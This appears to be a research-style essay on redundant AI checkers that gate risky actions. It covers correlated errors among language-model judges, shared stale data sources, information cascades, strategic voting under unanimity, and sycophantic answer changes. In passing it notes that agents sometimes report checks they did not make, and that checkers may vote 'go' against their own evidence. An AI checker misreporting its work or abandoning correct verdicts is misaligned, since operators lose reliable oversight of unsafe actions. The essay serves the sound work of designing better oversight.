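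The task was hard and partly a matter of opinion, and Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that had divided the annotators. The judges included GPT-4o and other old models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average correlation was only 0.206, and ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. The effective number of independent judges therefore varies with the task and the models, but in both studies it was far below the actual number.

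### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs of checkers cannot fully describe how errors overlap in a larger group. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 of 100 faulty scripts, and each pair has two misses in common. If all three pairs share the same two misses, those two scripts pass every checker, and the false-go rate under the all-must-agree rule is 2 percent. If each pair shares a different two, no script passes all three and the rate is zero. The individual miss rates and pairwise overlaps are the same in both cases.

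Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent, and a more detailed version predicted 2.3 percent.

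With only seventeen such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Any problem with an error in its answer key would also count as a failure of every model. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, the rate was 7.9 percent. On difficult science questions, it reached 12.7 percent when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. But a panel of five language models graded those answers, and the graders may also share errors.

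Voting cannot select a correct answer that no model has given, so a group in which every model fails on the same 5.2 percent of problems cannot exceed 94.8 percent accuracy. This limit is much like the ceiling Han derived for chains. But the 5.2 percent does not estimate how many unsafe actions would pass 67 checkers, because the models were solving problems, and a model that cannot solve a problem may still recognise a wrong solution.

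Choosing models from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. In a smaller set of 15 models, the average error correlation on mixed questions was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

### Copies, training and self-correction

Running copies of one model is the cheapest way to add checkers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) let copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies were worth hardly more. The ten-copy market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy alone.

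The copies in the market could see the current price, so some may have followed earlier bets. But when models answered separately, their errors still had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from four different families. Telling ten copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy.

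Begin and colleagues traced much of the overlap to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. They compared the same models before and after this stage and found that the correlation between repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The larger model also became more accurate, from 67.9 to 78.1 percent, so skipping this stage to gain diversity could make checkers less accurate. The study used only 50 questions per trial, drawn from a benchmark of common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the overlap.

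Two models with only small differences in training may still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their training random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing 38 models' repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts, because a different provider or architecture does not guarantee different behaviour.

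Overlap is greatest when an agent checks its own work, but the result of the check may also depend on who appears to have written the work. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted the same error either in the user's text or in text attributed to the model. The 64.5 percent blind spot that Han cites comes from this comparison, so it concerns planted errors, not the models' own mistakes. For those, Tsui reports only that presenting them as somebody else's helped the models catch "a measurable share". All 14 models were of an older kind that does not reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, which suggests that the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

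A company could therefore give the schema agent's script to a fresh copy of the same model and present it as someone else's work. The copy may catch errors that the agent would overlook in its own text, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

### The dispute over the baseline

Models' errors can be highly correlated because the events they forecast were hard to predict, even if the models share no fault. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models act almost as one. But each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was scored 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would therefore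 have a correlation of 1, even if neither had influenced the other. Some of the 0.77 thus reflects how unpredictable the events were.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make a more general objection. Models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Their reanalysis used the same two leaderboards as the study by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg had also co-written. They described the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

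Φ(*a* × θ + *d*),

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. (Φ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.) Once they allowed questions to differ in difficulty, most of the unexplained correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Their second experiment shows why this is inconclusive. The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' failures, so if all the models have learned the same misconception, it classes the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation left unexplained by difficulty almost vanished, but it returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the first leaderboard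 cannot show whether its models share faults that difficulty does not explain. On the second leaderboard, the models clustered by developer and family, which they regard as evidence of genuinely shared behaviour.

Kohli's experiment avoids part of this problem because it measured difficulty by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the nine judges and independent voting, or 13.5 percent with finer difficulty levels. This control is the best available answer to the objection, though a sentence pair that is easy for people could still be hard for any language model.

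The dispute matters mainly for how to reduce a gate's false-go rate. Eckhardt and Lee showed that difficulty alone can make separate checkers fail together, and an unsafe action gets through whatever the cause. If a fault is hard for any checker to see, the company has to make it easier to see, perhaps by testing the conversion on real customer records. But if the models share a misconception, a person or an ordinary program may catch the fault from the same material.

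### When voting works

Voting can be very effective against random errors. Meyerson and colleagues reported in November 2025 that voting had made it possible to complete a very long task. A hypothetical example shows how voting can do this and what can prevent it.

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and a model gets each step wrong 1 percent of the time, at random. The model would complete the task without an error about once in 23,000 runs. Taking the majority answer from three runs at every step would raise the success rate to 74 percent, and using five runs would raise it to 99 percent.

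Now suppose that one of the 1,000 steps misleads the model 60 percent of the time. Taking five votes gets that step right only 32 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single answer, so the whole task succeeds in about 31 percent of attempts. In the database move, repeated votes could correct an occasional miscount but would probably not help if the model regularly misunderstood the "customer notes" field.

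### Changing the model or changing the source

A checker that uses a different model may still read the same wrong data. Zheng and colleagues varied the model and the data source separately in their simulated benchmark. An agent proposed an operation, such as restarting a job or changing access rights, and two checkers had to approve it. The first checker was always Qwen3-4B, a small model, and it read data from the same upstream source as the proposing agent.

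The second checker was either another run of that model or a different small model, Phi-4-mini. It read either the shared data or a separately maintained copy. All four arrangements used exactly two checks. The table gives the results for 849 unsafe proposals, along with the error rates of the second checker on its own:

| Second checker | Both approved an unsafe proposal | Second checker alone approved an unsafe proposal | Second checker alone rejected a safe proposal |
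|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 75.4% | 12.6% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% | 63.6% | 31.4% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% | 25.4% | 62.8% |

Switching to an independent source with the same model reduced false go decisions by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 points for switching to a different model with the same source. The two effects were roughly additive.

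The first checker contributed little in any of these arrangements. Most of the improvement came from having one checker that was better informed or stricter. The first checker alone approved 75.0 percent of the unsafe proposals, and running it a second time on the same data reduced this by less than one percentage point. Even in the best arrangement, the two checkers together approved only 2.5 percentage points fewer than the second checker alone.

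Part of the model effect comes from Phi-4-mini being stricter. With the independent source, it rejected 62.8 percent of safe proposals, and its overall accuracy was only 53.7 percent, slightly lower than with the shared source. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 60.1 to 68.7 percent when it read the independent source. A designer who looked only at false gos would change both the model and the source, although that arrangement would block most of the useful work.

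A second data source helps less when it is stale too. When only the shared source was stale, two different models both approved 81.7 percent of unsafe proposals if they both read that source, but 7.3 percent if the second model read an independent one. When every source was stale, the rate with an independent source rose to 41.4 percent. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the language models with rule-based checkers whose own errors were independent by design. Two different checkers still approved 65.9 percent of unsafe proposals when they shared a source, compared with 22.8 percent when they did not.

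The experimenters chose how often data would be stale or incomplete, so the finding that changing the source was almost four times as valuable as changing the model may not hold in other systems. In a system with reliable data and hard questions of judgement, the model could matter more. The checkers were also much weaker than those a company would probably use. It seems safer to conclude only that a different model cannot make up for information missing from its data.

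The result did not hold for financial questions. Zheng and colleagues took 240 questions about figures in company documents and corrupted some of the tables the checkers read. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17 percent of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted shared table and 20 percent when it read the correct independent one. The proposing agent also gave wrong answers for 43.3 percent of the uncorrupted tables. An independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it, so a company should test its checkers on correct data before paying for a second source.

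### Corroboration or repetition

If several agents report the same thing, a coordinator needs to know whether they observed it separately. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that the coordinator cannot determine this from the reports alone. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. A single piece of evidence can similarly look like several, even if nobody intends to deceive.

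The proof needs only two reports. Suppose the backup copy is as likely to be complete as incomplete, and each agent's report is right 70 percent of the time. Both agents report that the copy is complete. If the second agent merely repeated the first one's report, the chance that the copy is complete is still 70 percent. If the two agents checked separately, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5 percent.

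The coordinator sees the same two messages in both cases. Any single probability it assigns will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in at least one case. A more capable coordinator has the same problem unless it also knows where the reports came from.

Bara also tested repeated reports by giving a small language model memos about the revenue of 300 fictional companies. The model had to calculate each company's total revenue from figures in its memo, and it read the same memo up to 32 times, reporting an estimate each time. A program combined these estimates into a range meant to contain the true revenue 95 percent of the time. The program treated every report as independent, so the range narrowed with each one. The range contained the true revenue in 94.0 percent of cases with one report, but in 26.3 percent with 32 reports from the same memo.

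The problem disappeared when the additional reports came from separate evidence. The range contained the true value in 40.0 percent of cases when all 16 reports came from one memo, and in 92.7 percent when they came from 16 independent memos about the same company. The program used the same method in both cases.

Reading the same memo again could have corrected random misreadings, but the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. Bara describes the expected squared error of an average of *m* reports as

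σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/*m*.

Here σ² is the error in the memo itself, ν² is the error from misreading it, and γ is the correlation between repeated misreadings. Only the last term shrinks as the number of reports grows. Bara estimated γ at 0.72. On a scale where the average company had a revenue of 500, the formula gives a typical error of about 87 for one report and 79 for a very large number of reports. Only better evidence or a reader that makes different mistakes can remove the remaining error.

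Comparing the wording of reports does not reliably identify repeated evidence. Bara tested a program that grouped four reports by the similarity of their explanations and treated each group as a separate source. Changing only the style of the explanations changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average. Quadrupling the true number of sources changed the number of groups by 0.04, a change that chance could explain.

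These experiments used one model, artificial memos and deliberately altered wording, so they do not show how often such failures occur in practice. They also measured numerical estimates rather than go/no-go verdicts, although the two-report proof applies directly to verdicts.

Bara adds that a model's training is itself a source of evidence. Two agents may read separate records but fill a gap with the same assumption from training. If training leads both to assume that an unfamiliar database field is obsolete, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

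### Four agents and one stale cache

Suppose the four database agents read from a status cache, a stored copy of system information, instead of querying every live system. The program that refreshes the cache every minute stops without warning at 01:20. At 01:25 a colleague adds a field to the old database format. By 01:45 an order is half written, and the disk with the backup has failed. None of this appears in the cache, so all four agents report go at 01:50.

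The schema, traffic and backup agents are all wrong, even if each reasoned correctly from what it read. The agents had different checks, so no other agent was looking for the same faults. If all four had checked the same condition, their four "go" decisions would have been one observation from 01:20.

Some invented figures show what different repairs could achieve. Suppose the new format has no place for an old field, and all four agents check for this fault. In 2 percent of such cases, the cache is stale and omits the field. In 5 percent, the language model that all four agents use wrongly treats the field as obsolete. Otherwise, each agent independently misses the fault one time in ten. An agent with a different model does not share the model's error, and an agent that reads the live database always gets data that includes the field.

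| Arrangement | False go when the field is missing |
|---|---|
| Four agents, same model and cache | 6.9% |
| One agent reads the live database | 5.2% |
| One agent uses a different model | 2.5% |
| One agent has a different model and reads the live database | 0.7% |

Unlike in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, changing the model helps more here than changing the source, because I assumed that the false belief was more common than a stale cache. Swapping those two rates would swap the two middle results. A company therefore needs to know which shared fault is more common before deciding what to change first.

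Unanimous agreement may deserve extra suspicion. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how often a majority of nine agents is wrong when the evidence is misleading in 10 percent of cases. They assumed that each agent is wrong 20 percent of the time with ordinary evidence and 90 percent of the time with misleading evidence. The majority is then wrong in 11.75 percent of all cases, but in 24.28 percent of unanimous ones. The rate is higher in unanimous cases because split votes usually come from ordinary evidence, and agents that all read the same misleading evidence often agree on the wrong answer.

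In this model, a company with a limited number of extra checks should use them on unanimous decisions first. But if agents are wrong only 80 percent of the time when the evidence is misleading, unanimous decisions are wrong in 10.00 percent of cases, and the company should check close votes first. Krishnamaneni and Kurni did not test real agents, so a company would have to measure which case applies to its own.

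### Recording where evidence came from

A gate can avoid counting one observation several times if it has a record of each verdict's evidence lineage, meaning the sources and steps behind its evidence. Zheng and colleagues recommend that software attach this lineage to every tool result. The gate should then treat checks with the same lineage as exposed to the same failure, even if different models ran them.

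For the schema agent, the record might look like this:

| Recorded with the verdict | Example | How the coordinating program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate source | Field list in the status cache | Finds other verdicts that used the cache |
| Upstream source | Live database, through the refresh program | Treats everything from the same refresh as one observation |
| Time of observation | 01:20 | Refuses the go because the data are 30 minutes old |
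| Version | Old format, version 41 | Compares it with the live version at the commit |
| Reports from other agents | None | Does not count a repeated report as a new observation |
| Language model | Name and version | Identifies checkers that may share a false belief |

The recorded time must be when someone or something observed the database, not when the agent read the cache. Otherwise the agent could truthfully report that it received its data ten seconds ago, even if the data were much older. The software that fetches the data should write the record, because agents sometimes report checks that they did not make.

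The record also lets the gate require gos based on different evidence, which a simple count cannot do. For the backup, it could require one go based on the spare server's restoration log and another based on customer records from the live database. Two gos based on the restoration log would not be enough. If one agent had only summarised the other's report, the gate would count their verdicts as one.

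The company cannot tell from the record how much weight a second reading of the same source deserves. A second reading may catch a random misreading, so giving it no weight would be too strict, but Bara's results show that giving it full weight can be badly misleading. The company would have to estimate how much the errors overlap by having its agents read the same records several times and comparing their errors.

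A lineage record can also be incomplete or false. Zheng and colleagues supplied the correct lineage in their experiment and did not test how a system could discover it or detect a forgery. Bara points out that sources with no recorded connection may still share a cause. For example, the live database and its independent copy could both have received a wrong field list from the same configuration file. The record would show two separate sources unless it included that file.

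## How checkers change when others also check

Two checkers that run on different models and read different sources can still be little more reliable than one if the second sees the first's verdict before giving its own. Economists, engineers and hospital researchers have studied this problem for decades. It comes from how the gate is arranged, so a designer can often reduce it without replacing the checkers.

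### Information cascades

People who choose one after another can learn from the choices they have seen, but this learning may soon stop. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) attributes this to informational cascades, in which each person does best to copy the people ahead, whatever their own information suggests.

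Suppose several agents check the same conversion script, one after another. The script has a 50 percent chance of being faulty. Each agent runs its own test, which gives the right result 70 percent of the time, and sees the earlier verdicts but not the tests behind them. Each agent tries to give the correct verdict, and follows its own test when the evidence is balanced.

1. Agent 1 has only its own test, so its verdict reveals the result.
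2. Agent 2 also reveals its result. If its test agrees with agent 1's verdict, it gives the same verdict. If not, the evidence is balanced and it follows its test.
3. Suppose both said go. Agent 3 now knows of two favourable results. Even if its own test is unfavourable, the count is two to one, so it says go.
4. Agent 4 knows that agent 3 would have said go in any case, so that verdict tells it nothing. It faces the same evidence as agent 3 did and also says go, as does every agent after it.

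If agents 1 and 2 disagree, their results cancel out and agent 3 starts afresh. The queue therefore settles on the answer of the first pair that agrees. Both members of a pair are right 49 percent of the time and both are wrong 9 percent of the time, so the queue settles on the wrong answer in 9/58 = 15.5 percent of cases. About 93 percent of queues settle within six agents.

Bikhchandani and colleagues have agents flip a coin when the evidence is balanced. The agents then settle on the wrong answer in 24.7 percent of cases, because agent 2 may have agreed with agent 1 only because of a coin flip, and agent 3 cannot tell whether it did.

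The table compares a long queue, using the first of these two rules, with nine agents that answer separately and take a majority vote:

| Accuracy of each test | One agent is wrong | The queue settles on the wrong answer | The majority of nine separate agents is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| 70% | 30% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.09% |

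Adding a hundred more agents would leave the queue's figures almost unchanged, but the separate agents' error would keep falling. The queue would do as well as the separate agents if each agent passed on its test result along with its verdict. Agent 9 would then have nine results to weigh, and a long enough run of unfavourable ones could reverse an early mistake.

Under the all-must-agree rule, only the first two agents' decisions matter in a cascade, because if both say go, all the others follow. The gate therefore opens for 9 percent of faulty scripts, whether the chain has three agents or ten. Ten agents checking independently would all pass a faulty script about once in 170,000 cases.

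This reasoning applies to repeated checks. With divided checks, an engineer who sees a hydrogen leak has no good reason to defer to colleagues who checked other systems, though he may still do so under pressure from managers, for example.

An agent that tries only to be right can also ignore its test result before any other agent has reported. Suppose 99 in 100 scripts are sound, and the test has the same error rates as before, 10 percent for false go and 5 percent for false no-go. An unfavourable result cuts the odds that the script is sound from 99 to 1 to 5.5 to 1. "Sound" is still the better guess, so the agent would answer "go" for every script. Agents should therefore report their test results at the gate, and the coordinating program should account for the background odds and the consequences of each kind of error.

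### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the theory with two urns in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark balls and one light ball. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Six people in turn then drew a ball privately, put it back and announced which urn they thought it was. Each earned money for a correct answer. Each draw had a two-in-three chance of indicating the right urn.

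In 56 rounds, the early announcements favoured one side strongly enough that a later player should have followed them against his own draw. Cascades formed in 41 of these rounds. Some were wrong because the first two players had both drawn the less common colour.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and varied the payments. In one version, players earned money when the group's majority was right, which gives early speakers a reason to announce what they drew. In another, players earned money for agreeing with the others, as experts might when their clients distrust an outlier, and Hung and Plott observed substantial cascades in this version. A company that scores its checking agents by how often they agree with the final decision would create a similar incentive.

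Real cascades are less stable than the theory predicts. In later experiments with much longer queues, someone often followed their own draw against the crowd, and the people behind them took notice. Wrong cascades broke more easily than right ones. This is somewhat reassuring for human teams, but it depends on some people ignoring the best strategy, and copies of one language model may not do that often enough.

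### When being asked reveals the earlier verdicts

Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate cascades with the example of submitting their own paper to a journal. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper will lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who learns of two rejections will lean further that way. Only rejections can build up this way, because the paper isn't submitted again once a journal accepts it.

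A chain that stops at the first no-go has the opposite bias. Each agent receives a script only if every earlier agent said go, so it can infer their verdicts even if nobody passes them on. If each test is right 70 percent of the time and the starting odds are even, agent 3 can infer two favourable results, which put the odds at 5.4 to 1 in favour of go. An unfavourable result of its own reduces those odds only to 2.3 to 1, which still favours go.

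Hiding the earlier verdicts does not solve this, because an agent can infer that a script reached it only because every earlier agent approved it. The coordinating program could send every script to every agent, including those already rejected, but the chain would then no longer save checks by stopping at the first no-go. A compromise is to pass on a random portion of the rejected scripts, so that an agent late in the chain knows it will regularly see faulty ones.

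### What a one-word verdict loses

In the cases so far, each agent could count all the earlier verdicts. In many chains, an agent hears only from the agent just before it, as the Launch Director hears one sentence on behalf of the launch team. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, derived a limit that applies to this case. They studied a single observer who can remember only one of *m* possible summaries and updates it by the same rule after each new observation. This is mathematically the same as a chain of agents that all follow one rule and pass on one of *m* possible messages.

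With even starting odds and tests that are right with probability *p*, their formula for the lowest possible error in the long run simplifies to

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵐ⁻¹).

For tests that are right 70 percent of the time, the results are:

| Possible messages | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|
| 2 (go or no-go) | 30% |
| 3 | 15.5% |
| 4 | 7.3% |
| 8 | 0.26% |
| 16 | 3 in a million |

When agents can send only two possible messages, an endless chain is no better than one agent. If each agent replaces the message it receives with its own result, the last agent is wrong 30 percent of the time. If each agent repeats the message it receives, the final message is just agent 1's result, which is also wrong 30 percent of the time. No fixed rule between these extremes does better in the long run.

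A third message, "unsure", helps because the chain then needs two steps to change its answer. An agent that receives "unsure" passes on its own result. An agent that receives "go" and gets an unfavourable result usually still passes on "go", but occasionally, at random, it passes on "unsure" instead. The chain therefore switches answers only when an unfavourable result changes the message to "unsure" and the next agent's result is also unfavourable. The rarer the random changes, the closer the chain gets to the 15.5 percent limit, but the longer it takes.

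The limit assumes that every agent follows the same rule and that no test result is overwhelmingly strong. If the rule can vary by position, three possible messages are enough to bring the error to zero eventually, but slowly. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (2008), in *On the Subexponential Decay of Detection Error Probabilities in Long Tandems*, proved that the error in a chain always falls more slowly than exponentially. When agents report separately to a centre, the error falls roughly as e^(−*cn*), where *n* is the number of agents and *c* depends on the quality of the tests. Tay and colleagues also showed that, under a mild condition on the tests, the error in a chain cannot fall much faster than e^(−*c*√*n*).

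If some number of separate agents reduces the error to 1 in 100, about twice as many will reduce it to 1 in 10,000. A long chain needs about four times as many agents for the same improvement, even at the best rate the bound allows.

Reports can pass through several levels without this loss if the number of levels stays fixed. *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008) proves that the error still falls exponentially when agents report through a tree of limited height. In a tree with *h* levels of reporting, at least roughly one agent in *h* is at the bottom and reports only what it observed itself. The number of these reports therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas in a chain only agent 1 makes one.

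Nine agents whose tests are each right 70 percent of the time could split into three groups of three. Each group would take a majority vote and send the result to a centre, which would take the majority of the three results. The centre would be wrong 12.0 percent of the time, which is worse than the 9.9 percent for one vote among all nine but better than the queue. This arrangement is a tree with only a few levels, as is a launch poll.

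Software agents in a chain have little reason to pass on only one word. Each could pass on a running total of the log odds from Aksu's formula, along with the test results behind it. If the tests are independent, the total alone keeps all the relevant information.

### Voting when everyone must agree

Checkers that don't communicate may still take each other into account if they know how their verdicts are combined. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this idea to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can therefore vote to convict, reasoning that if his vote matters, the other eleven have seen something that points to guilt and he is probably mistaken.

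The same reasoning can weaken a go/no-go gate. Suppose three agents test a script with the usual error rates, 99 in 100 scripts are sound, and a false go does as much harm as 100 false no-gos. An agent with an unfavourable result considers only the case where its verdict matters, which is when the other two have said go. If they reported honestly, the odds that the script is sound are about 496 to 1. This is above 100 to 1, so the agent does better to say go.

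But if all three agents reason like this, a go is no longer such good evidence. In the equilibrium where they all use the same strategy, each says go to just enough of the scripts that fail its test, chosen at random, that it gains nothing by changing. With three agents that share is 14 percent, and with ten it is 68 percent. The table shows the resulting errors:

| Arrangement | False go | False no-go |
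|---|---|---|
| Three agents, all must agree, honest | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Three agents, all must agree, strategic | 1.1% | 12.4% |
| Ten agents, all must agree, honest | one in ten billion | 40.1% |
| Ten agents, all must agree, strategic | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| Three agents, two must agree, honest | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Increasing the number of strategic agents from three to ten triples the rate of false gos, because each agent relies more on the others to be right. Ten strategic agents make both false gos and false no-gos more often than three honest agents under the two-of-three rule. Honesty is also each agent's best strategy under that rule.

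The problem arises here because the all-must-agree rule is too strict given the relative harm of a false go and a false no-go. If a false go did as much harm as 1,000 false no-gos, the odds of 496 to 1 would not be enough to justify a go. The rule would then be suitable, and an agent with an unfavourable result would do best to report it.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out two features of real juries: a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial, not an acquittal, and jurors talk before they vote. Coughlan showed that with either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then does better than any other rule.

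An objection is less final if it leads to a mistrial. In the example, suppose a no-go leads to a thorough second examination instead of a lost night. An agent with an unfavourable result then does best to object if that examination is less than about a fifth as bad as losing the night. Agents can also discuss their test results, which brings them all to the same odds. They then want the same decision, provided they agree on how bad each outcome would be. If they speak in turn, though, the discussion can start a cascade.

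Laboratory results match part of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people under majority rule and unanimity, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own information pointed to innocence. But contrary to the theory, the groups produced fewer wrong "convictions" under unanimity than under majority rule.

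Language models may or may not make such calculations about a combining rule. A designer can avoid encouraging them by not telling a checker how many others must agree and by leaving phrases such as "avoid needless delays" out of its instructions.

### People who share a check

People may put less effort into checking when others also check, even without calculating that they can. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Sagan gave it as one reason to doubt that extra guards improve security. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had people monitor an automated system for failures, either alone or with a second person. Those who shared the task checked the automation less, and having two monitors brought no clear advantage.

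People who check after someone or something else can miss more defects even when they appear to search just as thoroughly. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half believed a robot had already inspected the boards. Towards the end, when the robot had missed some defects, the people working after it found 3.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups searched about as much of each board for about as long, so a record of where they looked would not have revealed the difference.

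Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine. In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. They called a double check independent if each nurse worked out the answer alone, and primed if one nurse told the other something that might influence the result, such as the calculated dose.

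The hospital's policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check | Doses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete or none | 231 (6.5%) |

Nurses almost always double-checked doses when the policy required it, but the second nurse hardly ever judged the dose independently. For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no clear link between double-checking and errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 percent interval 0.65 to 1.21), though double-checking could still reduce the odds of an error by up to about a third. Only 36 doses were checked independently, too few to show what independent checks would achieve.

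For medicines outside the policy, nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 doses, and errors were less likely in those doses (odds ratio 0.71). The nurses may have taken the check more seriously because they had asked for it. But the study did not assign checks at random, so the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful in general.

### Language models that see other answers

A language model that sees another answer may correct its own mistake or give up a correct answer. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often it was right to begin with. Let *A* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *c* the share of right answers that it abandons. Seeing the other answers raises accuracy only if

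(1 − *A*) × *r* > *A* × *c*.

A checker that is right 90 percent of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one. If hearing from other checkers leads it to correct 40 percent of its mistakes but abandon 5 percent of its right answers, its accuracy falls to 89.5 percent. At the same rates, a more accurate checker would lose more, because it has more right answers to abandon and fewer mistakes to correct.

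In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions on mathematics and medicine, then contradicted their answers. The models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7 percent. The contradiction was correct whenever the model had been wrong, so the larger figure partly reflects how often these models, now old, made mistakes. The contradiction also came from a simulated user, and a model may change its answer more readily for a user than for another agent.

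In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) gave models advice from another model. The models changed their minds less often when they could see their own first answer while giving the final one. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with advice that supported it. A checker can therefore be too slow to change its answer in one arrangement and too quick in another, even if the script is the same.

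Longer exchanges between models can make their answers worse. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that models in a debate often moved from right to wrong answers after reading each other's reasoning. Accuracy sometimes fell over the rounds even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles and found that majority pressure discouraged models from correcting a shared mistake. Changing the speaking order helped little.

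In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of voting and discussion. On seven sets of questions, a plain majority vote accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate. In their mathematical model, discussion is as likely to pull an agent away from the right answer as towards it, so on average it changes nothing. This is consistent with the prediction market that Begin and colleagues ran, in which ten copies of an AI model did no better than one.

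Most of these experiments used quiz questions and tested models that companies have since replaced. Newer models may defend a correct answer better. To find out, a company would need to run its own checkers on scripts with known faults, once alone and once after seeing another checker's verdict, and count the changes in both directions, especially from no-go to go.

### Sealed verdicts, varied order and written reasons

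A verdict is sealed if nobody else can see it until everybody has answered. The coordinating program can seal the verdicts by holding them until the last one arrives. If the agents do not trust the program, each can first send a fingerprint of its verdict and reveal the verdict only after all the fingerprints are in. Each agent has to add a long random number to its verdict before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise anybody could compute the fingerprints of "go", "no-go" and "abstention" and see which one matched.

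Sealing prevents cascades and lets the agents work at the same time, which is faster than a chain. But the company pays for every check, including those a chain would have skipped after a no-go, and the agents cannot warn each other. If the traffic agent notices that a payment program is still writing to the database, the schema agent may need to know. Sealing also doesn't prevent errors that the checkers would share without any contact.

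The agents could share what they know after they have all given their verdicts. Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) tested two similar ideas in *Voting or Consensus?*. Results improved by up to 3.3 percent when every agent drafted an answer alone before the discussion, and by up to 7.4 percent when agents could see each other's earlier solutions but not talk. More rounds of discussion before a vote made results worse.

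For an action that is hard to undo, the gate could let an agent switch from go to no-go during this exchange, but require new evidence to switch from no-go to go. This would prevent a cascade from starting a bad action. It would also produce more false no-gos, since one mistaken objection may persuade other agents to stop a good action.

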